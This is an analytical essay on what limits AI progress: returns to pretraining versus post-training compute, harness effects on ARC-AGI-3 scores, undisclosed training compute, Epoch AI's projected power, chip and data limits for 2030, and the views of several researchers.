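The scores don't support those headlines very well. GPT-4.5 scored 11 points above GPT-4, or 8 to 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute, about the same as in the two Llama families. Some of the 11 points must have come from two years of improvements in methods and text, so the return on compute alone was lower and may have been falling. But it did not collapse, as it would have with a severe shortage of text. OpenAI's main problem was that a much cheaper way to improve models had just appeared.

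The new way was to spend more on post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its main training on text, or pretraining. Reinforcement learning is part of it. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch AI explains the change with round numbers:

1. Under the old methods, a model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training.
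2. With the methods behind reasoning models, the same $2 million of post-training allows pretraining to be about ten times smaller for the same performance. The total falls from $202 million to $22 million.
3. Tripling post-training now helps at least as much as tripling pretraining. The first costs another $4 million and the second another $400 million.

With this choice, a company would triple its post-training even if pretraining still worked exactly as well as before.

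OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably didn't. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs, and a larger model takes longer and costs more to run on each task. Reinforcement learning also needs a large supply of good tasks, which take time to write. OpenAI was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve, though OpenAI could have got that benefit by distilling a large one.

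So a better method beat a larger training run, as we would expect if algorithms were the binding constraint in early 2025. But this doesn't show that compute was unimportant. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and that most of the compute it used in 2024 went to experiments. OpenAI used less compute for the final run but more to search for a good one, as we would expect if the indirect hardware claim were true. OpenAI may also have used a larger model to write training text for GPT-5, in which case part of that model's compute belongs in GPT-5's total.

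The advantage of scaling post-training was also temporary. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, so it would grow from one per cent of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected OpenAI to return to larger runs for GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra* credits major investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This is consistent with the forecast, but nobody outside the company can confirm it without a figure for the training compute.

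### From 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional puzzle games with no instructions, so players must experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that builds tests of general intelligence, designed the games so that ordinary people could solve all of them.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model's score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the model needed, then squared. Using fewer actions than the person earns nothing extra. Squaring exaggerates both low scores and sudden rises, because a model that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1 per cent, while one that takes twice as many scores 25 per cent.

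At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37 per cent, and after a revision the following month the best launch score stood at 0.50. Later models did better on the same standard set-up:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best model at launch | 0.50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The last score is from September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on the same games with a different harness. The harness is the program that passes each frame of the game to the model, sends the model's action back and controls what the model can see of earlier turns. The model's parameters were the same in both cases.

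OpenAI had found the cause of the difference in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its staff. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two faults in the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and a few brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the history when it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on one setting that keeps the reasoning and another that replaces old history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

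ARC Prize's new harness for Astra works in the same way. It was also cheaper, at about $19,000 for the best run compared with $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the new harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

This gain needed no extra training compute or new training data, and it used less computation during the games. The nearest limit on Sol's score of 7.8 per cent had been a few lines of software that erased what the model had worked out. Low scores can therefore mislead anyone trying to find the binding constraint. In August 2026 someone could have read this one as a sign that language models needed more compute or a new architecture.

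But better memory helped so much only because the model could already use it. OpenAI trains its models to reason over a retained history, and the standard harness removed that history. Even on the standard harness, where the comparison is fair, the best score rose by more than 60 points in six months. That rise came from the models, through some mixture of compute, data and methods that their developers have not disclosed.

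Training data made for this kind of puzzle may account for part of Opus 5's improvement. Anthropic developed the model after the format of the games became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the result with Witness, a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 did very well on a Witness puzzle with common rules but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. These results are consistent with training on many similar games, though they cannot establish what data Anthropic used.

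Hand-built software can raise scores even further without any general ability. In tests reported at the launch, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1 per cent on one known game but zero on an unfamiliar one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who created the tests, accepts settings that a company offers to all its customers but not settings made for the games. By that standard, Astra's 99.9 per cent is a fair result.

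Small computers can now do well on these games too. ARC Prize runs a contest for open-source programs that work offline, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the winning score in December as 72.56 per cent. This shows that the games need much less hardware than the scores of March 2026 suggested. It is not evidence that a small machine has Astra's general ability, because entrants can design their programs around the games' format.

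Astra's play is also evidence about sample efficiency. In the new harness, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It had trained on far more text than any person could read, but it then learned unfamiliar games from less experience than people needed. So a training method that needs so much data can still produce a system that learns quickly afterwards, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. ARC Prize stresses that the games leave out the complexity and open-endedness of real life, and does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence.

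### What companies do not publish

The main gap in this evidence is the training compute of the 2026 models. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* puts a closed model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be about two and a half times Grok 4's compute, but the figure is an outsider's guess. Nobody can therefore say how much of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores came from larger runs.

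Estimates of training compute for slightly older models can be circular. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of Claude 3 Opus from the model's test scores. That is a sensible way to decide which models pass a legal compute threshold, but the estimate can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. In roughly the same period, the compute behind most of the best models grew less than threefold. The rest of the added capacity went to experiments, models that did not become the best, and serving customers. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

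The ability of a company's models follows its total computing capacity only loosely. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about two thirds of OpenAI's capacity and released models of similar ability. Meta's AI laboratory had more than half of OpenAI's capacity, but Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released that April, scored 17 points below GPT-5. But all five companies in the estimate had at least the equivalent of 600,000 H100s, so competing at the frontier seems to require a very large amount of computing power.

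### The limits expected by 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked how large a training run could become by 2030 if companies were willing to pay for it. Its researchers estimated four limits separately:

| Limit | What would be available to one developer | Largest training run, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
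| AI chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 4 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

They concluded that 2 × 10^29 FLOP was likely to be possible, 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. The power needed for such a run works out as follows:

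1. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 H100s. With cooling and other equipment, each needs up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in all.
2. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
3. By 2030, chips should do four times as much work per watt. Using 8-bit numbers should double that, and runs should last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
4. The run would then need about 200 times Llama 3.1's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

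That is more than the 5 gigawatts that supplied nearly 300 data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest cluster in the United States, at the time of the study.

Training compute has grown about as fast as the study assumed. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute used in the largest known training run grew 25-fold, which is almost exactly fourfold per year. Threefold growth per year from there would be enough to reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030.

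Power has been less of an obstacle than the study's ranking suggests. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that companies can build a gigawatt data centre in about two years. The largest data centre, xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and draws nearly a gigawatt. By the study's conversion from chips to FLOP, it could do a training run of about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP if it did nothing else for many months. That is already within the range the study gave for a single site in 2030, though near the bottom. OpenAI's total power use tripled each year to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At that rate it would pass 6 gigawatts early in 2027, though only part of that would be available for any one training run.

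Chips now look like the tighter limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, down from sixfold in 2023. If the compute available for one training run grew only that fast from the time of Grok 4, it would rise about 150-fold by the end of 2030, short of the 400-fold that the study's headline figure requires. Leading companies have outpaced chip production so far by taking a larger share of it. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* predicts that these companies will absorb much more of the supply within a few years, after which their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. Capital spending on AI is already near a trillion dollars a year, so a further acceleration would need dramatic changes in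 the economy.

Longer training runs have also added to the growth in compute, but that source of growth is nearly used up. Epoch AI finds that the length of leading training runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year, which accounts for about a third of past growth in compute. If a run would take more than about nine months, developers do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Leading runs should reach that length around 2027.

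The 2024 study may have underestimated the data constraint. By Chinchilla's rule, a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 800 trillion tokens, more than the 300 trillion tokens of usable human text that Epoch AI had estimated earlier that year. The study expected images, video and sound to triple the supply, and text written by models to add more. *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* predicts an earlier shortage. It estimates that the 2026 models had enough text, but that a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would have less than a quarter of what it needed.

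Latency has not limited training yet, since the study's lowest estimate of where it would is 6,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. Distance has not been a serious obstacle either, since OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

The study does not account for later changes in how companies use their compute. It measured progress by the largest training run, and it came out just before the first reasoning models. Since then, companies have gained a great deal from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Longer reasoning uses chips that could otherwise be used for training, so a chip shortage could slow progress well before anyone attempts a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP.

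### How people read the record

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 podcast interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that AI had now returned to an "age of research". Scaling had been attractive because a company could spend money on more text and chips and be fairly sure of getting a better model, but text is finite, and he did not expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform everything. He also thinks models generalise much worse than people do, which he regards as a problem of method. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 supports his view. He added that the new research would use very large computers, so his view is compatible with the indirect hardware claim.

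LeCun goes further and thinks that language models are the wrong kind of system, because they do not learn to predict the physical world. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against the broadest version of this claim. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in a compact algebraic notation of its own, which looks very much like building a model of a small world. But each game has a limited number of possible frames and follows exact rules, so the games do not test LeCun's main objection, which concerns scenes that nobody can list in advance, such as splashing water.

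The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike their training data, and that developers should combine them with symbolic programs, which apply explicit rules. He cites language models' growing use of code and other tools as support. The record partly supports him, since changing the software around the model raised Astra's score by 37 points. But that software only stored and summarised the model's own reasoning, and Astra wrote its symbolic notes without a built-in rule system.

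Ord argues that if reinforcement learning needs far more compute than pretraining for the same improvement, the rapid gains since 2024 should slow once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget. The ECI record does not show this yet, as the best score was still rising by 14 points a year in late 2026. But his argument is about how much compute each point takes, and the companies have stopped publishing the figures needed to test it.

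Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has long been among the most confident believers in scale, but even his view treats compute as one of several inputs that must grow together. By his own account, he wrote in 2017 that clever methods matter less than a few basic inputs, including raw compute, plenty of good and varied data, enough training time, and a training goal that keeps working as models grow. He sees reinforcement learning as a continuation of the same pattern. He also expects AI to speed up its own development, and there is some outside evidence for that. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, according to Globaia. METR warned that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

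Most of these judgements rest on test scores, which may not predict how well a model does ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the two with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.
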